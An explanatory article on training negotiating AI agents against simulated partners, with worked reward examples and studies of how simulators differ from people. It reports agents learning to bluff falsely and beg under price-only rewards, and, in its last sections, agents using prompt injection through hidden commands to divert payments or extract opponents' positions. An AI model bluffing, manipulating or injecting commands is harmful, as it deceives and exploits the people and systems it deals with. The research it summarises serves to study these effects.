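# Negotiating agents trained against simulated partners, and whether their tactics work on people

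## What is a simulated negotiation partner?

A simulated negotiation partner is a computer program that negotiates with an AI agent during training or testing, in place of the people the agent will meet later. The agent might be a buyer haggling over a price, a telephone sales agent or a player trading goods in a game. Developers use these programs because an agent that learns by trial and error needs thousands of negotiations. But the agent learns what works on the program, and people may react differently.

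Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products as cheaply as possible from another language model. In one of their transcripts, the product is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer may spend up to $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, but neither knows the other's figure. The buyer opens at $10. The seller refuses and says it won't go below $30, the buyer offers $25, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then replies, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts, although the buyer could have paid $26 more.

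Before each message, the seller model generated reasoning that the buyer could not see. Its reasoning before accepting treated the $30 cap as a fact, although three rounds remained and a counteroffer would have tested the cap. A person selling the cologne might also have accepted, since $30 still leaves a profit. A trader who hears "best offer" every day might have named another price, and some people would have stopped answering after the $10 offer.

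### The terms of a negotiation

*The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game* (Laroche, 2017) defines negotiation as a bargaining process in which parties with different aims look for common ground and try to reach an agreement. This is difficult because values are private, so each side knows what a deal is worth to itself but has to guess what it is worth to the other.

In price bargaining, the private value is a single number called the reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. The gap between the two parties' reservation prices is the surplus, and the final price divides it between them. In the cologne example, the buyer's reservation price is $56 and the seller's is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. At a price of $30, the buyer gets $26 of the surplus, about 79%, and the seller gets $6.76.

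Sometimes the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, so there is no surplus. The sensible result is then a walkaway, a negotiation that ends without a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating language models, includes such cases because any deal in them leaves at least one side worse off than no deal. When there is a surplus, a walkaway means neither side gets any of it.

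Dividing several items differs from settling a price because one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pizza. If Alice and Bob are equally hungry, every slice for Alice is one less for Bob, as in price bargaining. But if Alice is much hungrier, and Bob loves a thick crust while Alice only slightly prefers a thin one, Bob can give up slices in exchange for the crust and both come out ahead. Negotiating over several items also allows a new kind of deception, in which a party pretends to want something and then demands a concession for giving it up.

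### Learning from thousands of negotiations

The cologne buyer did not bluff before training. The same model offered $50 for the same bottle, and when the seller refused, it offered $56 and said this was its maximum.

Reinforcement learning made the difference. The agent plays a negotiation, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the moves which led to high scores become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Liu and colleagues used the buyer's share of the surplus as the score. Where a surplus exists, the formula is

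score = (buyer's budget − final price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

A deal at $30 therefore scores 0.79, and a deal at $56 scores 0. Walking away also scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

For each product, the buyer bargains eight times in parallel, and the algorithm compares the eight scores. Suppose seven attempts end at $40, scoring 0.49 each, and the eighth ends at $30 because the buyer bluffed. The eighth score is well above the average of 0.53, so the algorithm makes the messages in that attempt more likely and those in the other seven slightly less likely. Each adjustment uses 64 products, or 512 negotiations, so sixty adjustments take about 30,000 negotiations.

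The score does not depend on whether the buyer's statements are true. The developers did not tell the buyer to bluff, but their instructions encouraged it by asking for the lowest possible price and giving a sample message that claims a tight budget and offers $10. The trained buyer's opening line is almost the same as that message. The instructions contain no similar example of a false final offer.

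The seller in this training was a copy of the model the buyer started from, and it stayed the same throughout. A simulated partner that doesn't change while the agent trains against it is called a fixed partner. Negotiation between copies of one model is called self-play. Only the buyer learned in this case, but in other experiments both copies learn. To find out whether an agent's skill extends beyond its training, researchers test it on a held-out partner, which is one it did not train against.

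### The kinds of simulated partner

The oldest kind follows hand-written rules. The best-known example, according to *MUSE* (2026), is a simulator from 2007 that works through a stack of goals. Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, wrote a rule-based partner for a small game of trading wheat, rock and sheep. It never asks for a resource it does not need, and it gives away a resource it needs only when it has more than enough. One version ignores what the agent says it needs, while another, which they call gullible, treats those claims as true. Researchers still build such partners. In *TERMS-Bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, the program draws a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and fixed rules with some randomness turn these into offers. Because the researchers know the partner's hidden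 state exactly, they can work out why an agent got a poor deal.

A second approach is to train a model on negotiations between people to predict what a person would write next. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this with 5,808 human dialogues. They then used the model as a fixed partner for a learning agent, because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

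With large language models, developers can skip the data collection and instruct an existing model to play a seller or a customer. This is now the most common way to simulate users in general. The cologne seller is one such partner. Its instructions are to get the highest price it can, keep its cost secret and quit rather than sell at a loss, and a separate check blocks any deal below cost. The check prevents the crudest mistakes, but a buyer can still exploit a seller that gives in too early at a profitable price.

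Developers train most such models to be helpful assistants, which may not prepare them well to play a stubborn customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, teaching it to produce the human half. Given a short description of what the person wants and the conversation so far, the model writes the person's next message or ends the conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds reinforcement learning on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour to training on human conversations. People who ask ChatGPT for help rarely have a reason to haggle with it, so a model of how they write may still be a poor model of how they bargain.

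Finally, the partner can be a second agent that is also learning. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a car sales agent and a simulated customer together. The sales agent is rewarded mainly for getting permission to contact the customer again, and the customer for behaving realistically and deciding rationally. Since the customer keeps changing, a trick that works early in training may stop working later. However, another language model judges the customer, and the customer can only become as realistic as that model's judgment allows.

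All five kinds save money and time. Efstathiou and Lemon ran 1.5 million games against each of their main partners. Replacing one of these partners with people would cost $225,000 at the 15 cents per dialogue that Lewis and colleagues paid their human negotiators, and the agent would have to wait for people to type. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulation is also safer, because people don't have to interact with an undertrained model.

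### Hard bargaining, bluffing, lying and manipulation

Offering $10 for a bottle that one would buy at $56 is hard bargaining, which is demanding but involves no false statement. "I can go no higher" is a bluff, a false statement about one's own limits or intentions. Claiming that a shop down the road sold the same cologne for $25, when no such shop existed, would have been a lie about a fact the seller might rely on.

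Manipulation is influence that works through false beliefs or weaknesses of judgement rather than through relevant reasons or openly hard bargaining. In Efstathiou and Lemon's trading game, an agent that needs wheat can announce "I really need rock". The gullible partner then becomes less willing to give up rock and more willing to give up wheat. Manipulation is defined by how a move takes effect, so it overlaps with the other categories. A successful lie is manipulation, and so is a bluff that the other side believes. An agent can also manipulate without saying anything false, by repeating the same plea until a tired person gives in.

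Human negotiators find some misleading tactics acceptable. Ohio State University's *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998) describes a survey in which Roy Lewicki and Robert Robinson asked 1,056 business students to rate 18 tactics from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more appropriate ones. An opening demand far beyond what one hopes to get scored 5.84, and the students also found it acceptable to bluff about the deal they would take. Intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position scored 1.99. Ordinary customers may well be stricter, since the respondents were taking negotiation courses, and the women, older students and those with more work experience accepted fewer of the tactics.

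Legal ethics in the United States makes about the same distinction. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But the official comment to the rule ordinarily excludes estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement from this category, as PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”* explains. A lawyer who inflates a cost when they know the true figure is $20 per employee has broken the rule, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024). But the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) impose no general duty to tell the other side relevant facts.

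People tolerate bluffing in negotiation because experienced negotiators know that a final offer is often not final, and they discount it. A simulated partner that takes the words literally is credulous, meaning that it readily accepts claims it cannot check. An agent trained against it learns that bluffs are worth more than they may be elsewhere. If the agent's score counts only the price, the agent also has little reason to avoid unethical tactics, because the score does not distinguish them from ethical ones. Schweitzer (2005) treats it as an open question whether even people, who know there is a difference, can keep ethical and unethical competitive tactics apart in practice.

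### What can happen when the partner is a person

A tactic that an agent learned from a simulated partner may also work on people. Making a very low opening offer is a reasonable candidate, because people do it to one another and consider it fair.

Training against a simulated partner may also have no effect on how well an agent does with people. Suh and colleagues found something like this with conversational assistants, which do not negotiate. They trained one assistant against a language model playing a user, and its scores with that model rose. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred the trained version to the untrained one about 51% of the time, no better than chance.

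Or the tactic may make people distrust the agent and walk away. Training led the agents built by Lewis and colleagues to reach fewer deals with people, and Laroche concluded from their experiment that negotiation skill is hard to transfer from simulated to real users, even when the simulated user has learned from human data.

The average price isn't enough to distinguish these outcomes, because it covers only signed deals. If the agent gains nothing without a deal, its expected gain is the probability of a deal multiplied by the average gain per deal. Suppose an agent that doesn't use a certain bluff closes 90% of its negotiations and keeps half of the surplus each time, for an expected share of 45%. With the bluff, it keeps 70% of the surplus in each signed deal, but only 60% of people sign, so its expected share falls to 42%.

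The overall result can also mislead. Wang and colleagues call it a static-counterpart mismatch when an agent earns less with new partners than with the fixed one it trained against, but that measure combines the effects of all the agent's tactics. The cologne buyer opened very low and then lied about its limit, and a person might well tolerate the low offer but resent the lie.

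## Why does training reward tactics that fit one partner?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the cologne buyer could learn from its score that an offer above its budget ended the negotiation with −1, and that presenting a low price as a "best offer" could make the seller give in. The budget penalty is a rule the developers wrote into the task, but giving in to a "best offer" is a habit of one language model, and another seller might not share it. The training algorithm can't distinguish the rule from the habit because it receives both as conversations with scores.

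### The partner as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the agent that determines what happens after it acts, such as the walls of a maze it is learning to escape. A negotiating agent sends a message and gets a reply, so its environment includes whatever produces the reply. Suh and colleagues describe an assistant's user as the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next step, given the conversation so far and the agent's latest message.

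A fixed partner always responds by the same rule. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out that once the other players in a game are fixed, learning to play best against them becomes an ordinary single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. This is convenient for developers, but it also means that the algorithm can learn a simulated seller's weaknesses in the same way it would learn the shortcuts in a maze.

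Game theorists call the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent a best response. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker, contrasts it with a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that no opponent can expect to profit. A best response earns at least as much as the equilibrium strategy against the opponent it fits, but other players may be able to exploit it badly. Bargaining doesn't offer the same safe alternative, because both sides can lose if one walks away.

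A partner is easier to exploit when its replies are more predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested this with customer-service agents, which do not bargain but do learn from a simulated customer. An agent trained twice against the same customer, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The only difference was the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the customer highly predictable, the agent learned faster and earned higher rewards than at 1.0.

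Then the team let a different model, GPT-4.1, play the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek, its training partner, stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested it only with DeepSeek would have missed the drop. The agent trained with the more varied customer eventually scored higher with GPT-4.1. According to the team, the first agent had picked up phrasings that drew favourable replies from DeepSeek in particular.

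Agents can also adapt too closely to a partner that is still learning. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in several simple games, repeating each training run with a different random seed. They then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag, the mismatched pairs earned 34.2% less than the original pairs on a small map and 71.7% less on the largest. In a game of collecting apples, where the players hardly need to react to each other, the loss was 0.3%. Negotiation is closer to laser tag, because an agent can't get a deal without the other side's reply.

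### Average reward in training and in use

Wang and colleagues calculate the static-counterpart mismatch as a difference between two averages, where the partners met in use can be people or programs:

mismatch = average reward with the training partner − average reward with the partners met in use

To see how a mismatch arises, suppose an agent can make only two offers. If the other side accepts, a demand earns the agent 8 points and a fair offer earns it 6. A refusal ends the negotiation and earns it nothing.

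| Offer | Value of a deal | Simulated partner accepts | People accept | Average reward in training | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 8 | 90% | 50% | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Fair offer | 6 | 95% | 95% | 5.7 | 5.7 |

In training, the demand earns 7.2 points on average and the fair offer earns 5.7, so the algorithm raises the probability of the demand until the agent never makes the fair offer. People accept only half of the agent's demands, so it averages 4.0 points with them, a mismatch of 3.2. Learning to make demands lowered the agent's score with people by only 1.7 points, because an agent that stuck to fair offers would have averaged 5.7.

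The simulated partner accepts the demand far too often, and this error leads the agent to a bad choice only because it changes which tactic earns more. The demand beats the fair offer only if the partner accepts it more than about 71% of the time (5.7 divided by 8). If the simulated partner accepted it 70% of the time, it would still be much more likely than people to accept, but the agent would learn to make the fair offer, which is also the better choice with people.

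An agent's reward in training can overstate how well it will do with people, even if the simulated partner is accurate on average. For example, five tactics might each earn 5 points with people but 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 with the simulated partner. The errors average to zero, but the agent will settle on the tactic that earns 6, and its reward will fall by a point when it negotiates with people. Training selects tactics that the simulated partner over-rewards, and an agent that can type any sentence has a great many tactics to select from.

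### The mismatch as a covariance

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues rewrite the mismatch as a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The quantities are the reward from a conversation and how much rarer that conversation would be with the new partners than with the training partner.

The second quantity comes from a ratio called the weight: the probability of the conversation with a new partner, divided by its probability with the training partner. The agent's own messages cancel out of this ratio because the agent is the same in both cases, and only the partner's replies count. If there are several new partners, one averages the ratio over them. A conversation with a weight of 5 is five times as common in use as in training, and one with a weight of 0.5 is half as common. The identity is then

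mismatch = Cov(reward, 1 − weight)

where the covariance runs over conversations with the training partner.

Weighting the reward of each training conversation makes the conversation count as often as it would in use, so the average weighted reward is the average reward with the new partners. Subtracting this from the average training reward gives the mismatch, which equals the average of reward × (1 − weight). Since the weights average 1, (1 − weight) averages 0, so the mismatch is the covariance between reward and (1 − weight).

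In the example, the agent makes the demand and only two conversations are possible:

- The simulated partner accepts 90% of the time and people 50%. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, so 1 − weight is 4/9. The reward is 8.
- The simulated partner refuses 10% of the time and people 50%. The weight is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so 1 − weight is −4. The reward is 0.

The average of 1 − weight is 0.9 × 4/9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0, as it should be. The covariance is 0.9 × 8 × 4/9 + 0.1 × 0 × (−4) = 3.2, the same figure as before. The whole mismatch comes from acceptances, which earn a high reward and are less common with people than with the simulated partner.

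The identity holds only if the training partner could give every reply that the new partners give. The appendix states this condition the wrong way round, assuming that the new partners could give every reply the training partner gives. That isn't needed, because a reply that new partners never give gets a weight of 0. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) states the condition in the correct direction for a related problem, predicting how a new recommendation system would perform from the records of an old one. The old system must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

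The difference matters most when the simulated partner is very gullible. Suppose it never refuses the demand. The agent then earns 8 points in training and still 4 with people, so the true mismatch is 4. But the formula gives a mismatch of 0, because every training conversation has the same reward, 8, and the same weight, 0.5, and the covariance of two constants is 0. The error comes from taking the average weight to be 1, when here it is 0.5. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same failure as the main problem when the old records do not cover everything a new system might do.

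Training can also miss rewards that come from replies the simulated partner never gives. Suppose a fifth of people answer the demand with a counteroffer instead of refusing, and the counteroffer leads to a deal worth 5 points. That adds a point to the agent's average with people. If the simulated partner never makes counteroffers, no reweighting of the training conversations can recover that point. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is off by exactly the reward from the missing actions.

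Even when the condition holds, developers can rarely calculate the weights for people, because nobody knows how likely a person is to type a particular sentence. The identity is more useful for directing developers to the kinds of conversation that earn high rewards in training but that people seldom have.

### One bluff, three possible effects

Now let the agent add a false claim to its demand: "This is my final offer." The simulated partner believes it and accepts 97% of the time instead of 90%, so the average training reward rises from 7.2 to 7.76. People might react in any of these ways:

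| Effect of the bluff on people | People accept | Average reward in training | Average reward with people | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It persuades some of them | 65% | 7.76 | 5.2 | 2.56 |
| It makes no difference | 50% | 7.76 | 4.0 | 3.76 |
| It makes some of them walk away | 35% | 7.76 | 2.8 | 4.96 |

The training reward is 7.76 in every row, so the algorithm reinforces the bluff equally, whichever row is correct. More negotiations with the same partner would only make the 7.76 estimate more precise. To find out which row is correct, developers need to test the bluff on people or on a simulated partner that reacts to bluffs as people do.

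The mismatch is also a poor guide to how useful the bluff is with people. It rises from 3.2 to 3.76 when the bluff makes no difference to them, entirely because the simulated partner has become easier to persuade. When the bluff does persuade people, the mismatch falls, but the agent still scores 5.2 points, less than the 5.7 it could have scored with fair offers.

### A drop does not prove exploitation

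An agent may do worse with people simply because they are tougher than the simulated partner. Suppose an agent always makes the fair offer, which the simulated partner accepts 95% of the time and people accept 80% of the time. Its average reward falls from 5.7 with the simulated partner to 4.8 with people. The mismatch is 0.9 and the covariance is positive, although the agent has no trick that works only on the simulated partner. Wang and colleagues read a positive covariance as a sign that the agent collects its reward in conversations specific to the training partner. In this example, those conversations are ordinary acceptances of a fair offer, which people also give, but less often.

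*MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of its customer-service tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading language models played the users. The researchers had not trained the agent against any of those simulated users, so the gap is not evidence that it had learned to exploit them.

Other changes between training and use can also make an agent perform worse, even if its training partner wasn't gullible. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between software negotiators, including one trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations. That agent found far fewer matches once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. A version trained alongside rivals avoided this problem but failed because its numerical inputs in use differed from those in training.

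### The share of the gain that carries over

A fairer measure compares the trained agent with its untrained version, and tests both with the training partner and with the new ones:

share = (trained − untrained, with new partners) / (trained − untrained, with the training partner)

If the new partners are tougher, the untrained agent's score will usually fall too, so subtracting it removes that part of the drop. A share of 100% means training helped as much with the new partners as with the old one. A share of 0% means it didn't help with the new partners, and a negative share means it lowered the agent's score with them.

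Suh and colleagues trained several assistants and had language models judge their conversations, with scores given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Training one assistant against a role-playing language model raised its score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5, a gain of 20 points. With a second simulator, which the researchers had fine-tuned on real users' messages, the untrained assistant scored 60.9 and the trained one 72.9, a gain of 12 points, or 60% of the gain with the first. The trained assistant scored 15.6 points lower with the second simulator than with the first, but this drop overstates the failure to generalise, because the untrained assistant already scored 7.6 points lower, almost half the difference.

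*Loyal Agents* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that must protect a client's interests while the other side tries to get information out of them. Training against one language model cut leakage by 43.42 percentage points with that opponent and by 37.55 points with one not used in training, so 86.5% of the reduction carried over.

If the untrained agent in the worked example makes the fair offer, it earns 5.7 points with either partner. Learning to make the demand without the bluff raises its training reward by 1.5 points and lowers its reward with people by 1.7, so the share is about −113%. Judging the bluff separately requires comparing two agents that differ only in whether they bluff. The bluff adds 0.56 points in training. Depending on the case, it adds 1.2 points with people, makes no difference or subtracts 1.2, so the share is about 214%, 0% or −214%. The training reward is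 the same in all three cases, while the share differs but can be calculated only after people have negotiated with both agents.

Those large percentages also show that the share is unreliable when training brings only a small gain. The divisor is then close to zero, so a little noise in the scores can change the share a lot. It is safer to report the two gains along with the share.

A share below 100% does not prove exploitation either. Suppose new partners accept every offer half as often as the simulated partner does. The demand then earns 3.6 points instead of 7.2, and the fair offer earns 2.85 instead of 5.7. The demand is still the better choice, but the gain from choosing it falls from 1.5 points to 0.75, a share of 50%. A clearly negative share is stronger evidence that the agent learned a bad tactic, because it would have done better without the training.

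Some of the negotiating agents that Wang and colleagues trained began as general-purpose models and had to learn the game's format as well as how to bargain. Such an agent can gain a lot just by learning to submit valid offers. This skill helps with any partner, so the agent can earn a high share even if its bargaining tactics fail outside training.

Developers often use held-out programs instead of people to measure how much of its gain an agent keeps with new partners, and the result may be too optimistic. The assistant trained by Suh and colleagues kept 60% of its gain with a simulator based on human messages, but people did not clearly prefer it to the untrained version.

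A high share also does not mean that a tactic is acceptable. The bluff's share is highest, at 214%, when people believe the lie.

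## How do simulated partners differ from people?

A difference between a simulated partner and people misleads the agent only if it changes which tactic earns more. Some of these differences come from how developers build the partner, and others from weaknesses that language models share.

### Imitation models agree too readily

The imitation model that Lewis and colleagues used as a fixed partner was trained on dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls. People reached a deal in 80.1% of these dialogues, so the training data contained few examples of someone refusing a deal to the end.

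The model agrees more often than the people it learned from. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, with neither copy learning, 87.9% of the dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% when it negotiated with people.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that such a model may accept offers too readily partly because of how it chooses its words. There are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counteroffer. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to the reply "deal" and spreads the other 60% evenly over 30 sentences that each make a counteroffer. Each of those sentences then has a probability of only 2%, so "deal" is by far the most likely single reply, even though counteroffers are more likely overall.

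The researchers also ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If each reply were a single choice, this would raise the probability of "deal" in the example from 40% to 93%. A low temperature makes the text more fluent, but here it also makes the partner more agreeable.

People playing the same game often chose to leave with no points rather than give in to an opponent who would not compromise. The imitation model seldom did this, so an agent training against it could hold out for more at little risk. The agent could also rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the model than on people. The people in the original dialogues were mostly honest, so the model had few examples of how to respond to a lie.

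Other researchers had the same problem. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) compared several new agents on the same dataset, and the simulated partner was again a model trained to imitate the dialogues in that dataset.

### Language models are polite and tell too much

A language model that plays a customer from written instructions has different faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured them in customer service, where the two sides do not bargain. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the real world.

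The team used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests such as changing a booking or processing a return while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The team recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers from the same instructions, three per task, and compared them with 31 language models. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

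The study compared simulated customers with people on four kinds of behaviour. The first was communication style. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. The second was how customers give out information. People tended to wait until the agent asked, whereas simulators put names, email addresses and order numbers in their first messages. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, gave 4.8 such details per message, and people gave 2.6.

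The third was clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, but UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%. The last was the reaction to errors. Some people told the agent that its behaviour was ridiculous, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of its messages, and people did so in 8.4%. These percentages cover all messages, including those that did not follow an error, so they are only a rough guide to how customers react to errors.

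To combine such measures, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score for each:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The researchers averaged the scores within each of four kinds of behaviour, then combined the four averages with two more scores, which measured how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings matched those with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

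Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people. The researchers attribute those lower rates to the fine-tuned models' failure to follow instructions, not to greater realism.

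A simulator can produce realistic results even if it doesn't write like a person. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Its rates with two groups of people differed by 8.1 points. A simulator's politeness alone may therefore do little harm to an agent's training.

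Simulated partners also rate agents higher than people do, which matters when an agent's reward depends on how satisfied its partner is. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent exceeded people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% of the scale for overall performance.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in the same house sale. The buyer's reservation price was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. When copies of GPT-4.1-mini negotiated with each other, with neither learning, they typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus. Sellers played by three of the four models often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. A buyer trained against them could learn to wait for that number instead of learning to bargain. The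 people in the study were playing a role and had no money at stake. Someone haggling with their own money would have more reason to hold back information, because giving it away could lose them money.

### More realistic personas

Telling a simulator to be more difficult can make it less like people. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of its messages containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people and showed less emotion than before.

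*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces hand-written personas with personas found by automated search. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who answers only one question at a time. The search favours versions of the program whose simulated customers resemble real ones and cover a wide range of human behaviour. The personas change how the customer communicates but not the customer's goal.

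In a blind test on retail conversations, 16 people judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time for the new personas, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. The team then fine-tuned one agent partly on conversations with the new personas and another only on conversations with the standard simulator. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 36.4% of its tasks and the second 29.5%. With roughly 120 chats per agent, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

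The search scores 19 features of how customers write, including message length, politeness and how often they push back, but none shows whether a customer would believe a "final offer".

### Knowing what the other side wants and not using it

A car dealer who finds out that a buyer badly wants a premium interior can offer it in exchange for a higher price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, neither of them learning, negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. The researchers scored a contract's value to each side from 0, the point at which that side would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

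In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. There were 100 negotiations of each kind:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Value to buyer | Value to seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069, which is more than three times its standard error and so unlikely to be noise. The seller lost 0.044, which is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it did harm.

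The sellers' reasoning shows that informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, often early in the negotiation. But the sellers then gave the buyer what it wanted without charging for it. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

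The researchers next required that before every offer, both sides state what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

It isn't clear why the sellers were so accommodating. Training to be helpful can't be the whole explanation, because the same model was less accommodating as the buyer. Perhaps selling a car is closer than buying one to the customer service that assistants often perform. A buyer trained against such a seller would learn to ask for every extra, because extras cost it nothing. The experiment had no human sellers, so it does not show whether a human dealer would have charged for them.

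The models tested by Shah and colleagues also failed to take advantage of a strong position. The researchers varied the strength of each side's position by changing how good its alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. With o4-mini on both sides, the house typically sold for less when the seller was in a strong position ($226,300) than when the seller was in a weak one ($235,000). An agent training against such a partner has little chance to learn when to press harder and when to give way.

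Comparing profits alone can miss these differences. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could gain as much surplus as people did, but bargained differently.

### Emotion, the order of offers and hidden instructions

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models negotiate with one another. In one set of experiments, copies of GPT-4 played each other without any learning. Telling one copy to beg and feign desperation could raise its payoff by 20%.

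The researchers told another copy to insult and humiliate its opponent while they divided $100. It got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But more games ended without a deal, which left both sides with nothing, and its average payoff stayed at about $49. An agent that learned from its average payoff would therefore have little reason to use insults, but it would have a reason to beg.

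A transcript in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) shows how such an appeal can work. The seller's cost is 40 and the buyer can pay up to 60. The seller opens at 80 and acts desperate, which the buyer, in its private reasoning, correctly identifies as a likely tactic. Later the seller claims it can't go any lower without defaulting on its loans. The buyer then reasons that the seller's emotional state suggests a true bottom line, and decides to accept 50.

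A person might have given in too. Researchers don't yet know how closely emotional language models resemble emotional people, according to *Deal Me Maybe* (2026).

The order in which offers arrive can affect a simulated buyer's choice more than what the offers contain. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other models represented the businesses. The buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A sales agent trained in such a market would learn to reply quickly but would gain little from improving its offer.

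Some businesses in the market advertised with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two smaller models paid the dishonest businesses more often.

A language model may also follow a command hidden in the other side's messages as if the developer had written it, because it receives those messages in the same form as the developer's instructions. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. In the Microsoft market, it often diverted all of the more vulnerable models' payments to the dishonest business.

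Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, saw the same weakness affect the results of a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents run on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations against one another, and the one that claimed the most value for itself used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions. This is a partner-specific tactic, meaning one that works because of a quirk of the partner and loses its value with others. A person who received the same message would probably just be puzzled by it.

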